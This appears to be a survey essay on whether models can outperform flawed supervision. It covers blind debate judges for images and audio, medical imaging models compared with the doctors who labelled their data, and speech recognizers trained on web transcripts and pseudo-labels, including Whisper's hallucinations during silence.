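A blind judge can check whether an argument is logical. In one of Adhikari and Lapata's examples, the question is whether a picture has fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. A debater counts two cars and one minivan and concludes that there are fewer cars. A judge can tell without the picture that this conclusion contradicts the debater's own counts. The judge also noticed that this debater's description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky.

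Checking for consistency helps the judge less when both sides contradict themselves. In another example, the two Molmo models debate whether New Jersey or Georgia is darker on a map. One answers Georgia in the first round and New Jersey in the second, while the other does the reverse. The judge can tell that both are unreliable but not which state is darker.

A judge that cannot see the image can also choose the more plausible answer, which works surprisingly well on many benchmarks. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers about chest X-rays without the images. It beat the leading multimodal models and human radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark. The wording of the questions evidently reveals a lot about the answers. But on a set of chest X-ray questions that do require the image, a much larger text-only model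 had a balanced accuracy of 53%, about the same as guessing, according to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026).

Even judges that receive the image often get little from it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, GPT-4o agreed with people's preferences between two answers 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of these cases, so always choosing that answer would have matched their preferences slightly more often than GPT-4o did. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was right only half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

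The image matters far more for some questions than for others. In a test of 79 multiple-choice questions about images in *The Cost of Language* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer 94% of the time with the image and 48% without it. The researchers selected these questions partly by their correct answers and used different settings for the two conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

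Judging answers by plausibility fails when the picture is unusual. Liu and colleagues tested several models on a photograph of a man ironing clothes on a board attached to a moving taxi. One model answered that he was drying his clothes on the hood of his car. A judge that couldn't see the photograph might well prefer that answer to the correct one.

Speech raises the same problem, since a transcript of "great, thanks" doesn't show whether the speaker meant it. However, *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) reports that a judge reading only transcripts matched or beat one that heard the audio on two benchmarks of spoken answers. Either most of those comparisons depended on the words, or the audio judge made poor use of the audio. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) includes tests that give a text-only model the transcript and a written description of the speaker's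 tone. The model then has the missing information but depends on whoever described the tone, just as a judge that cannot see the image depends on the debaters.

A blind judge's instructions can also cause errors. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests whether models point out that an image is unrelated to the question. GPT-4o-mini, reading only the answers, missed 134 of 190 answers that a judge with the image had marked as doing so. Its instructions were written for missing images, not unrelated ones, so better instructions would probably have prevented many of these errors.

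### When both debaters are wrong

If two debaters agree on a false description, a blind judge has no evidence against it. In Adhikari and Lapata's experiments, such cases don't reach the judge if the debaters also give the same answer. The MME figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O were both wrong on about 220 questions, more than half of Qwen2.5-VL's roughly 400 errors, compared with about 120 if their errors were independent. A more skilled judge would not correct these shared errors.

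It would help to choose debaters that make different mistakes and to give the judge some evidence it can trust. Adhikari and Lapata suggest letting the judge see part of the image. For example, a debater could settle the argument about the two states' colors by showing the judge a small crop of the map. The judge would need some ability to process images, but it could be a much weaker vision model than the debaters. It would then see a piece of the image that neither side can fake, as the judge did in the MNIST game but not in Adhikari and Lapata's debates.

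## Medical imaging models and the readers who labelled their data

Unlike a blind judge, a doctor who labels a medical image can see all of it, but doctors still make many mistakes. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs graded by doctors, so the weak supervisors were people rather than small models standing in for them. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and doctors who graded a photograph twice repeated their own grade 70.7% of the time.

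### A better reference than the labels

If a doctor overlooks a small hemorrhage and a model trained on that doctor's labels finds it, a test that treats the doctor's label as correct will count the finding as an error. Researchers can show that a model beats its labelers only by scoring both against something more reliable, such as a panel of experts who discuss each case, a biopsy, or the patient's later outcome. Biopsies and outcomes don't depend on anyone's reading of the image, but doctors mostly take biopsies from patients who already look ill, so there are few from healthy people.

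Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much a panel improves on a single grader. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. They first worked alone, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a grade. Judged by these final grades, each specialist alone had caught 74% to 82% of the moderate or worse cases, and a majority vote of the three had caught 88%. In 22 of the 25 cases the vote missed, the majority had seen no disease.

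A poor reference can also hide real improvements. Krause and colleagues gave their model sharper images and measured how well it separated eyes with any retinopathy from healthy ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Sharper images raised the AUC by less than 0.01 when the reference was the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was the panel's grades.

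Many tests of medical AI use weaker references than this. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test devices that analyze images of the eye. One grader labeled 29 of them, three or more labeled 41, and the number of graders was missing for 54. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* counted a grade as correct if the model and a human grader agreed on it and specialists had not reviewed the photograph. This doesn't change the difference in accuracy between the two, but it makes both look more accurate than they are if they share mistakes.

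A study's conclusion can depend on whose labels it treats as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from an imperfect AI model trained on the labels of a public image collection. When scored against labels from the same collection, the students were 60.4% accurate without the advice and 65.3% accurate with it. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the X-rays and found 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the advice and 80.8% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Some of the original gain may have come from students copying mistakes that the model shared with the collection's labels. The panel isn't a perfect reference either, since its members agreed only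 modestly before their discussion.

### Individual slips and shared habits

Averaging the labels of many readers removes only part of their error. Suppose each reader's measurement is off by a habit $h$ that all readers share, plus a slip of that reader's own. If the slips are independent, average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ readers has an expected squared error of

$$h^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

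If readers share a bias of 3 points and each also makes random errors of about 6 points, one reader is typically off by 6.7 points and the average of nine readers by 3.6. Adding more readers never brings the error below 3 points, because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias. A network trained on one label per image averages out the random errors in much the same way, so it keeps the shared bias too.

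Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists grade the photographs. The table shows, in percent, how often the ophthalmologists missed a moderate or worse case and how often they wrongly reported one. The last column gives the error rates expected from their vote if the three made their errors independently.

| | A | B | C | Majority vote | Vote, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
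| Missed cases | 24.8 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| False alarms | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Voting reduced missed cases almost as much as it would have if the ophthalmologists' errors were independent. It didn't reduce false alarms, so the ophthalmologists must have raised many of them for the same eyes. In 20 of the 31 false alarms, the panel graded the eye as mild, so these were partly disagreements about where moderate disease begins. The panel's specialists settled many such cases by agreeing on more precise definitions, which isn't possible in a vote.

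Dust and marks on the camera lens also caused shared errors, because they can look like microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. They accounted for 39 of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' vote and the panel, and in 33 of those 39 the vote was too severe. The same mark can appear in many photographs from one camera, so a network could learn to treat it as a sign of disease.

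### Modeling each doctor separately

Guan and colleagues first trained a small network on handwritten digits. With correct labels, it misclassified 1.01% of the test digits. When they changed half of the training labels to random wrong digits, the error rose only to 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it was 8.23%. The network started from random weights and the wrong labels followed no pattern, so the result shows only that a network can average out noise, as in the earlier experiments on random label errors.

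Guan and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on 126,522 photographs of the retina, graded by 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees. Such networks are usually trained to predict a photograph's average grade. Guan and colleagues instead gave one network 31 output layers, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others together. Each output layer learned only from the photographs that its doctor or group had graded. For a new photograph, each output layer predicts a grade, and the network averages the 31 predictions.

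The most successful version also learns how much weight to give each modeled doctor. If the doctors in a set $I$ graded a photograph, the models of all the other doctors have to predict the average of those grades:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\notin I} w_i\, p_i}{\sum_{i\notin I} w_i} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} l_i$$

Here $l_i$ is the grade that doctor $i$ gave, $p_i$ is the prediction of that doctor's model and $w_i$ is the model's weight. For example, if two doctors graded a photograph, the other 29 models are used together to predict the average of those two grades. A model gains weight if it predicts the other doctors' grades well, and also if its errors differ from those of the other models, since such errors partly cancel out in the average. A grading habit that all the doctors share doesn't lower any model's weight.

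For the test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 photographs and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The results are averages of ten runs.

| What the network learned to predict | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| The average grade | 23.83 |
| A grade adjusted for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.74 |
| Each doctor separately, with equal weights | 21.86 |
| Each doctor separately, with learned weights | 20.58 |

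The best method graded about 115 more photographs correctly than the usual approach. Most of the gain came from modeling each doctor separately, before any weighting. But Guan and colleagues don't report how well the doctors' grades matched the panel's, so we can't tell whether the network beat its labelers. They also had no panel grades for the training photographs, so they couldn't train a network on the panel's grades to measure the ceiling.

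Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs, nearly all with ordinary grades, and compared it with three ophthalmologists. It agreed with the panel about as well as a single ophthalmologist did, but less well than the majority vote of all three. Its weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the individual doctors and 0.87 for their majority vote. The team had set the model to miss as few cases as possible. It detected 97% of moderate or worse cases, far more than any of the doctors, but also raised false alarms on nearly 8% of the other eyes.

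### One reader's labels for training, three readers' labels for testing

In *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection*, Gordaliza, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find multiple sclerosis lesions in the brain's outer layer, which are hard to see on ordinary scans. One neurologist marked the lesions in 39 patients for training and 30 for testing. Two more experts then reviewed the test scans, corrected the outlines and added lesions the neurologist had missed.

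The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real lesions a model finds with the share of its marks that are real lesions. The best model's median F1 was 0.615 against the marks of the neurologist who labelled its data and 0.667 against the three experts' consensus. The model had probably found some lesions that the neurologist overlooked, which counted as false alarms in the first comparison. The increase is modest, though, and half of the patients had scores below 0.34 or above 0.84.

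The model still probably didn't outperform the neurologist. The experts created the consensus by revising the neurologist's marks, so the original marks would almost certainly score well above 0.667 against the consensus. A fairer test would have a new group of experts mark the scans from scratch. The networks also started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain any improvement over their labels.

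### The heart-function trial

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and sonographer assessments of ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. In a hospital, a sonographer usually traces the chamber on an ultrasound video, and a cardiologist checks the tracing and adjusts it if necessary. In the trial, 3,495 ultrasound examinations were randomly assigned to have the first tracing made by either an AI model or one of 25 sonographers. Ten cardiologists then made the final measurement without knowing who had made the first tracing. They guessed who had made it correctly in only 32% of cases, guessed wrongly in 24% and were unsure in the rest.

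The main outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the first measurement by more than 5 percentage points.

| | AI first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,740 | 1,755 |
| Changed by more than 5 points (%) | 16.8 | 27.2 |
| Average change (points) | 2.79 | 3.77 |
| Average difference from an earlier cardiologist's reading (points) | 6.29 | 7.23 |

The first two comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a cardiologist who starts from someone else's tracing tends to stay close to it. He et al. call this anchoring, and it makes any plausible first tracing look accurate. The last row partly avoids this problem, because a cardiologist had made the earlier reading during normal care, without seeing the trial's tracings. The AI group was still closer to that reading, by about one point, but the reading is one person's measurement and has its own errors.

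The trial probably does not show that the model surpassed the people who labelled its training data. The model learned from 144,184 Stanford videos, and the trial took place at another hospital, Cedars-Sinai. According to Stanford University, a registered sonographer measured the videos in the smaller, public Stanford dataset and a senior specialist verified the measurements. Stanford AIMI's *EchoNet-Dynamic Cardiac Ultrasound* gives a similar account of the tracings. The larger training set probably got its labels in the same way. If so, the model learned from sonographers and cardiologists working together, but the trial showed only that it beat sonographers working alone, who are a weaker group.

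An earlier study of the same kind of model, *Video-based AI for beat-to-beat assessment of cardiac function* (Ouyang, He and colleagues, 2020), gives some idea of how good the labels were. On the videos where the model and the original human measurement differed most, clinicians who didn't know which was which preferred the model's estimate 43% of the time. So in many of these videos, though not most, the model was right and the test label was wrong.

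Ouyang and colleagues also had two sonographers examine each of 55 patients on the same day. The model's two estimates differed by a median of 2.6 points, while the human measurements differed by about 5. One would expect this from a model that has averaged out its labelers' random errors, but it doesn't show that the model is more accurate, because a model with a consistent bias would be just as repeatable. MRI scans of the same hearts could show which is more accurate, if the model and the sonographer-cardiologist pairs were both scored against them in the same way.

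### Models that learn their readers' habits

Some habits are specific to one reader. A doctor may, for example, consistently outline tumors too large or too small. *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025) reports on networks that were each trained on one expert's outlines, using two datasets with several experts. The networks did well when tested against the same expert's outlines but clearly worse against another expert's. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025), networks were also more similar to each other when the experts they learned from were more similar. One of the four experts drew smaller areas than the rest, and the network trained on those outlines did much worse than the others.

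Other habits are common to a whole profession. Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, so they may leave out findings that don't matter for that question. Reports are a cheap source of labels because hospitals already have them. Kooklan (2026), in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, examined labels that a language model had extracted from the reports of 4,407 knee MRI scans. Experts who labeled 58 of the scans directly from the images saw excess fluid in 35 of the knees. Radiologists had reported no excess fluid in 13 of those 35 and hadn't mentioned it in another 4.

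Kooklan compared the report labels with the predictions of an image model trained on them. The model had been pretrained on other radiology images, and it made each prediction for a scan it had not trained on. The table shows the AUC of the report labels and of the model's predictions, both measured against the experts.

| Finding | Report labels | Image model trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Torn anterior cruciate ligament | 0.996 | 0.912 |
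| Osteoarthritis behind the kneecap | 0.945 | 0.809 |
| Excess fluid | 0.820 | 0.957 |
| Bone bruise | 0.865 | 0.947 |
| Inflamed joint lining | 0.783 | 0.840 |
| Average of all 12 findings | 0.892 | 0.896 |

On average the student only matched its labels, but it was much better at detecting fluid. It apparently learned what fluid looks like from the reports that did mention it, and then recognized fluid in knees whose reports left it out. Some of its advantage may also come from the AUC, which gives a model credit for ranking cases that have the same report label. With only 58 expert-labeled scans, the results for single findings are rough.

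Kooklan also documents a case in which a model matched its labels better by fitting a bias. Radiology reports mention certain findings more often for some types of scanner than for others. Adjusting a model's predictions for these rates improved their agreement with the reports but not with the experts. The adjustment had captured how radiologists write, or perhaps which patients go to which scanner. A team without expert labels would have mistaken it for an improvement.

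### More labels or better ones?

A hospital with a limited budget can have one reader label many images or a panel label a few. If errors are random, spreading the readers out is better. Guan and colleagues measure the value of a label by its mutual information with the truth, which is how much the label reveals about the correct answer. For ten digits, a correct label carries 2.3 units and a label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 of the noisy labels should be worth

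$$60{,}000 \times \frac{0.044}{2.3} \approx 1{,}150$$

correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. The same calculation works for doctors who are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Three of them labeling three different images provide 0.58 units in total, while a majority vote of the three on one image provides 0.36. More single-reader labels don't help with shared habits, though, because every new label repeats them.

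Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *Good Enough?*, varied both the quality and the number of labels, using labels made by models instead of doctors. They took four collections of abdominal scans, with 100 to 5,200 scans each, and replaced the original organ outlines with outlines from seven different models. Networks trained on better outlines performed better, especially in the small collections. In the largest collection, further improvements soon stopped helping. The collections also contain different organs, so size may not be the only reason for this difference.

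When Jaus and colleagues used the outlines only for pretraining and then trained the network further on good labels, even the worst outlines, which overlapped poorly with the originals, worked about as well as the others. This fits the earlier success of pretraining on unreliable hashtags.

In two studies with human labelers, a smaller set of more reliable labels gave better results than a larger set of less reliable ones, at least on small datasets. For *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* (Bravo, Frias and colleagues, 2025), four readers identified the part of the stomach shown in 8,834 images. Training on only the images on which two readers agreed gave an average F1 of 87.05 out of 100, compared with 84.82 for a larger set labeled by one reader. However, images on which readers agree are also easier, and labeling them takes twice as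 much work.

*Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* compares medical annotators with people who have no medical training. Adding a second medical annotator to the first raised a network's overlap score by 9.2%, while adding three non-medical annotators instead raised it by 5.8%. When there were already two medical annotators, adding a third raised the score by 6.9%, while adding two non-medical annotators raised it by only 1.8%. The non-medical annotators drew simpler outlines, so their lack of training may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

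Better labels don't always produce a better student. Kooklan averaged the report labels with the image model's predictions, which raised agreement with the experts from 0.892 to 0.927. But a new network trained on the averaged labels scored 0.872 on a hidden test, slightly below the 0.877 it scored when trained on the report labels alone.

A panel's time may be better spent on choosing and testing models than on labeling training data. Krause and colleagues had panel grades for only 3,737 of their development images and used them to select the model's settings, including image resolution. They credit these grades with a substantial improvement, but the size of the benefit is unclear because they also enlarged the training set, changed the network, and didn't test the same model with settings selected on ordinary grades.

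### What pretraining contributes

Only two of these experiments involve a pretrained student that was trained on human labels and scored against experts. Guan and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, and Kooklan used one pretrained on radiology images. Neither compared it with the same network trained from random weights, so the gains could still come mostly from averaging out noise. Only Kooklan scored the student and its labels against the same experts, and the average difference of 0.004 is well within the margin of error.

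The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because Krause and colleagues have published their panel's grades for Messidor-2, a public set of retinal photographs. A team could train two copies of a network, one starting from random weights and one pretrained, on the same single-doctor grades for other photographs, then score both networks and the doctors against the panel's grades on Messidor-2. If only the pretrained network beat the doctors, averaging out the doctors' random errors would not be enough to explain the gain.

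## Speech recognition from flawed transcripts

Careful transcripts are expensive because someone has to listen to every recording and type it out. Speech researchers therefore train recognizers on two cheaper kinds of label: text that people or software have already posted online with the audio, and pseudo-labels from an existing recognizer.

The usual score is word error rate (WER). It compares a recognizer's output with a correct transcript of $N$ words and counts the wrong words (substitutions, $S$), the missing words (deletions, $D$) and the extra words (insertions, $I$):

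$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If someone says "turn left at the second light" and the recognizer writes "so turn left at second night", it has added "so", dropped "the" and replaced "light" with "night". That is three errors in six spoken words, a WER of 50%. A lower WER is better. WER can exceed 100% if the recognizer adds many words, and it is undefined for silence because $N$ is then zero.

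### Whisper's web transcripts

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper recognizers on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Whisper's encoder processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. Its decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, much like a language model, using the audio and the text so far.

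The team removed duplicate transcripts and those in a different language from the audio, but kept English transcripts of non-English speech as translation data. They also trained a first model and inspected by hand the largest sources on which it had high error rates. Many of these sources had transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio.

Radford and colleagues also tried to remove transcripts produced by other speech recognizers. These often have no commas or paragraphs, or are entirely in capitals or lowercase. A recognizer leaves out what it can't easily determine from sound, and it tends to repeat the same mistake whenever the same difficulty comes up. A model trained on its output would learn the omissions and mistakes as if they were correct. They call this style "transcript-ese", but their evidence that it does harm came from research on translation, and they didn't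 measure its effect on Whisper.

Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) made that measurement in *OLMoASR*, where they rebuilt Whisper with public data. They trained a 39-million-parameter model on English web transcripts filtered in different ways. The table shows its average WER on 14 sets of short recordings.

| Transcripts removed | Hours kept (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37.2 |
| Mostly uppercase or mostly lowercase | 68 | 32.4 |
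| With repeated lines | 60 | 22.7 |
| With repeated lines or mostly uppercase | 57 | 21.9 |
| Very different from a recognizer's output | 45 | 20.7 |

Odd capitalization and repeated lines are both signs of machine-written text, so removing such text seems to help. The last filter mainly catches text that doesn't match the audio. Machine-written transcripts would mostly pass it, since the outputs of two recognizers tend to be more similar to each other than to unrelated text. Mismatched text is therefore probably at least as harmful as machine-written text, though the filters overlap because repeated lines also misalign the text with the audio.

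### Results on unfamiliar recordings

Radford and colleagues tested Whisper without training it on data from any of the test collections. They compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a network that learned features from unlabeled audio before its developers fine-tuned it on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test. On 13 other tests, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Some of this gap may come from Whisper's decoder, which also works as a language model, because wav2vec 2.0 had no language model in this comparison.

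On 25 recordings, professional transcribers' word error rate (WER) was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. These scores depend on software that standardizes the text first, so that "$68 million" and "sixty-eight million dollars" count as the same. Whisper's developers built this software alongside the model, and on a few datasets it lowers Whisper's WER more than it lowers other models'.

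Whisper may well be more accurate than its training transcripts, but Radford and colleagues don't report how accurate those were, and they have no ceiling (the same model trained on correct transcripts) to compare it with. They worried that accuracy might stop improving once it reached the quality of the data. For a medium-sized model, increasing the training data from 54,000 to 681,000 hours lowered the average word error rate in English by only one percentage point, from 10.9% to 9.9%. They suggest that the gain may have been small because the model was approaching human accuracy.

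### Text during silence

One of Whisper's faults clearly came from its transcripts. Early versions guessed speakers' names, nearly always wrongly, because many web transcripts include names that a listener couldn't work out from 30 seconds of audio. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without these names stopped this.

Whisper's best-known fault is writing text when nobody is speaking, and the origin of this fault is harder to establish. Zolkepli (2026) found in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that the large-v3 version wrote words for 62% of 42 recordings of quiet background noise and 97% of 600 music clips. Rates depend heavily on the recordings and on what counts as text. Barański and colleagues found in an earlier study, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), that the same version wrote something for 40.3% of recordings without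 speech.

Whisper also invents text when it transcribes recordings of speech, particularly around long pauses. Zolkepli describes a study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence.

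The wording of the text Whisper invents suggests that it comes from the training transcripts. Common examples are "thank you for watching" and the French subtitle credit "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", which *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) includes in its lists of phrases to filter out. People hardly ever say the credit aloud, so Whisper almost certainly learned it from subtitles.

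This doesn't explain why Whisper writes text during silence. Its training data included some segments without speech, and it has a special output to mark them. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) suggests that the data may have included too few examples of silence with an empty transcript. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) points to the design instead, because a decoder that uses its own earlier text to predict what comes next can keep writing fluently with little support from the audio.

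Further training on audio without speech greatly reduces the problem without changing the model's design. One model trained this way, based on Whisper's turbo version, wrote words for 17% of the quiet recordings, down from 60% for the original. But it had partly learned to write less in general. When a speaker actually said one of the stock phrases, it transcribed the phrase only 41% of the time, compared with 68% for the original.

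Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of the stock phrases to the training data, so that the model also had examples where writing the phrases was correct. The added recordings reduced invented words on real audio without speech in 31 of 33 paired training runs, and improved recognition of the spoken phrases in 32.

These results show that training data can largely fix the problem, but not that bad transcripts caused it. A better test of the cause would be to train two models from scratch, one on the usual web transcripts and one on the same transcripts with the text that appears over silence removed. Ngo and colleagues' data and code would make this possible.

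### Noisy student training for speech

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition*, adapted Google's Noisy Student method from images to speech. Their first experiment used correct transcripts for 100 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings and treated the other 860 hours as unlabeled. Each round has six steps:

1. Train a recognizer on the transcribed audio with SpecAugment, which blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency.
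2. Combine the recognizer with a language model trained only on text. The language model favors likely wording, such as "turn left at the second light" over "turn left at the second night".
3. Use the combined system to transcribe the unlabeled audio.
4. Filter out transcripts with low scores.
5. Balance the remaining transcripts so that their words are about as frequent as in the correct ones.
6. Train a new recognizer on the correct and machine-made transcripts together, again with SpecAugment, and return to step 2.

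The filter has to correct for length, because long transcripts get lower raw scores than short ones. For a transcript of $\ell$ tokens with a combined score of $\mathcal{S}$, it computes

$$s = \frac{\mathcal{S} - \mu\ell - \beta}{\sigma\sqrt{\ell}},$$

where $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ come from transcripts of a small validation set. The numerator compares the score with what is typical for that length, and the denominator is the usual spread. If 25-token transcripts typically score −5 with a spread of 1.5, one that scores −2 gets an $s$ of 2. The first round kept only transcripts above 1. Later rounds lowered the cutoff to 0.5, 0 and −1, and the fifth kept everything.

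A second experiment used correct transcripts for all 960 hours of LibriSpeech and another 60,000 hours of unlabeled audiobooks. It replaced the first experiment's filtering with balancing. The table gives WER in percent on LibriSpeech's clean and harder test sets.

| | 100 hours transcribed: clean | Harder | 960 hours transcribed: clean | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recognizer | 5.5 | 16.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
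| After four rounds | 4.5 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| After four rounds, with language model | 4.2 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Park and colleagues report the intermediate rounds only in a graph. In the first experiment, a fifth round brought no further improvement. The large gain on the harder test probably comes partly from the choice of audio, because the 100 transcribed hours were all clean, while the unlabeled audio included 500 hours of harder recordings.

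### What lets the student beat its teacher

The language model adds information that the first recognizer lacks, because it was trained on far more text than the transcripts contain. Most of the improvement remains when the student runs without the language model. But the language model helped write the student's labels, so the student may have learned some of that information from them. Park and colleagues don't report a run in which the first recognizer labeled the audio without the language model.

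Filtering helped when the starting recognizer was poor. Relaxing the cutoff over five rounds worked better than relaxing it over two, even with similar amounts of data. In the second experiment, the same gradual filtering gave exactly the same word error rate (WER) as no filtering. The starting recognizer's unfiltered transcripts in that experiment already had a WER of about 3% on the validation set.

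Balancing lowered accuracy in the first experiment because it discarded about half of the machine-made transcripts. When there were 60,000 hours of audio to choose from, balancing reduced the word error rate on the harder validation set from 4.5% to 4.3%. Stronger augmentation helped slightly in later rounds, but every run used some augmentation. The first experiment used the same network throughout, so a larger one isn't necessary.

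A newer experiment separates the effect of self-supervised pretraining from that of machine-made labels. In *GigaSpeech 3*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) built recognizers for five Arabic dialects, with 51 to 63 hours of human transcripts for each. They first trained a recognizer on these transcripts alone. They then pretrained a new network to predict hidden stretches of audio in thousands of hours of unlabeled speech, and fine-tuned it on the same transcripts. This second model labeled the web audio. The students started from random weights and trained only on its labels, which covered 4,400 to 11,500 hours of audio per dialect.

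The table gives WER in percent. The last two rows show Qwen3-ASR, a larger pretrained recognizer that the team also trained on the labels.

| | Algerian | Iraqi | Saudi | Syrian | Egyptian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts only | 53.5 | 42.5 | 13.2 | 58.9 | 43.9 | 42.4 |
| With pretraining (the labeler) | 38.5 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| Student from random weights | 33.6 | 30.0 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 29.3 | 23.9 |
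| Qwen3-ASR before training | 63.4 | 41.3 | 25.9 | 18.5 | 59.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR after training, given the dialect | 39.3 | 30.5 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 32.9 | 26.2 |

Pretraining lowered the average WER by 16.5 points, and training a new student on the labels lowered it by another 2.1. For Saudi and Syrian, the team also repeated the cycle of filtering, training and relabeling four times. The Saudi student started slightly worse than its labeler, with a WER of 13.13% compared with 12.98%, but beat it after refinement, reaching 12.42% after two rounds and 12.12% after four. The Syrian student was already better than its labeler, at 14.95% compared with 15.11%, and improved to 14.51% and then 14.25% over the same rounds.

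Unlike Noisy Student's image classifiers, these students beat their teachers after training on pseudo-labels alone. One likely reason is that their training audio came from the same kind of web channels as the test audio. They also trained on about a hundred times as much labeled speech as their teachers, so they could average out many random errors in the pseudo-labels.

### Do larger students gain more?

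Qwen3-ASR is the closest example here of a strong student with weak supervisors, since it has 1.7 billion parameters and the labelers are compact. Training on their labels improved it greatly, but on average it remained slightly worse than the labelers and beat them only on the Iraqi and Syrian dialects. When it had to identify the dialect itself, its average word error rate was 31.2% and it did worse than the labelers on all five dialects.

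The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3-ASR, because it had to cover every dialect while each labeler specialized in one. Still, much of its improvement was catching up with its supervisors. Liu and colleagues emphasize the improvement over the original model, which shows that the labels are useful but not that the student surpassed the labelers.

*End-to-End Spoken Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) reports another disappointing result with a larger student, in turning a language learner's speech into grammatically correct text. Labels for about 2,500 hours of speech, produced by systems based on a small Whisper model, helped small students but did not improve a large Whisper model. Labels from large models didn't help much either once the student had also trained on human labels, so the weak labeler may not have been the main problem.

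### Models trained on Whisper's labels

Whisper has itself become a common labeler. Koluguri and colleagues at NVIDIA used large-v3 to transcribe speech in 25 European languages. They started with about 1.06 million hours and kept 643,000. Their filters removed transcripts with repeated phrases, implausibly long words, common hallucinations, the wrong language, or too many or too few characters for the length of the audio. A model trained on 14,000 hours of English parliamentary speech labeled this way had a WER of 12.57% on a set of public benchmarks, compared with 12.68% for one trained on 23,500 hours from an earlier pipeline that also used Whisper.

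*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) presents two open recognizers trained largely on these labels. It reports that Canary, with about a billion parameters, beats Whisper large-v3 on English and runs ten times as fast. Zolkepli gives average word error rates of 8.1% for Canary and 9.9% for Whisper across Canary's 25 languages.

Canary beats Whisper, its labeler, but its training also included 227,000 hours of human-labeled data for recognition and translation. After pretraining on the full mixture, its WER was 11.0% on FLEURS, a test that covers all 25 languages. A final stage that favored the best data lowered this to 8.4%. If Zolkepli's averages also come from FLEURS, as seems likely, Canary had a higher WER than Whisper until that stage. Canary is also smaller than Whisper, so the result is closer to distillation with extra human labels than to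 weak-to-strong generalization.

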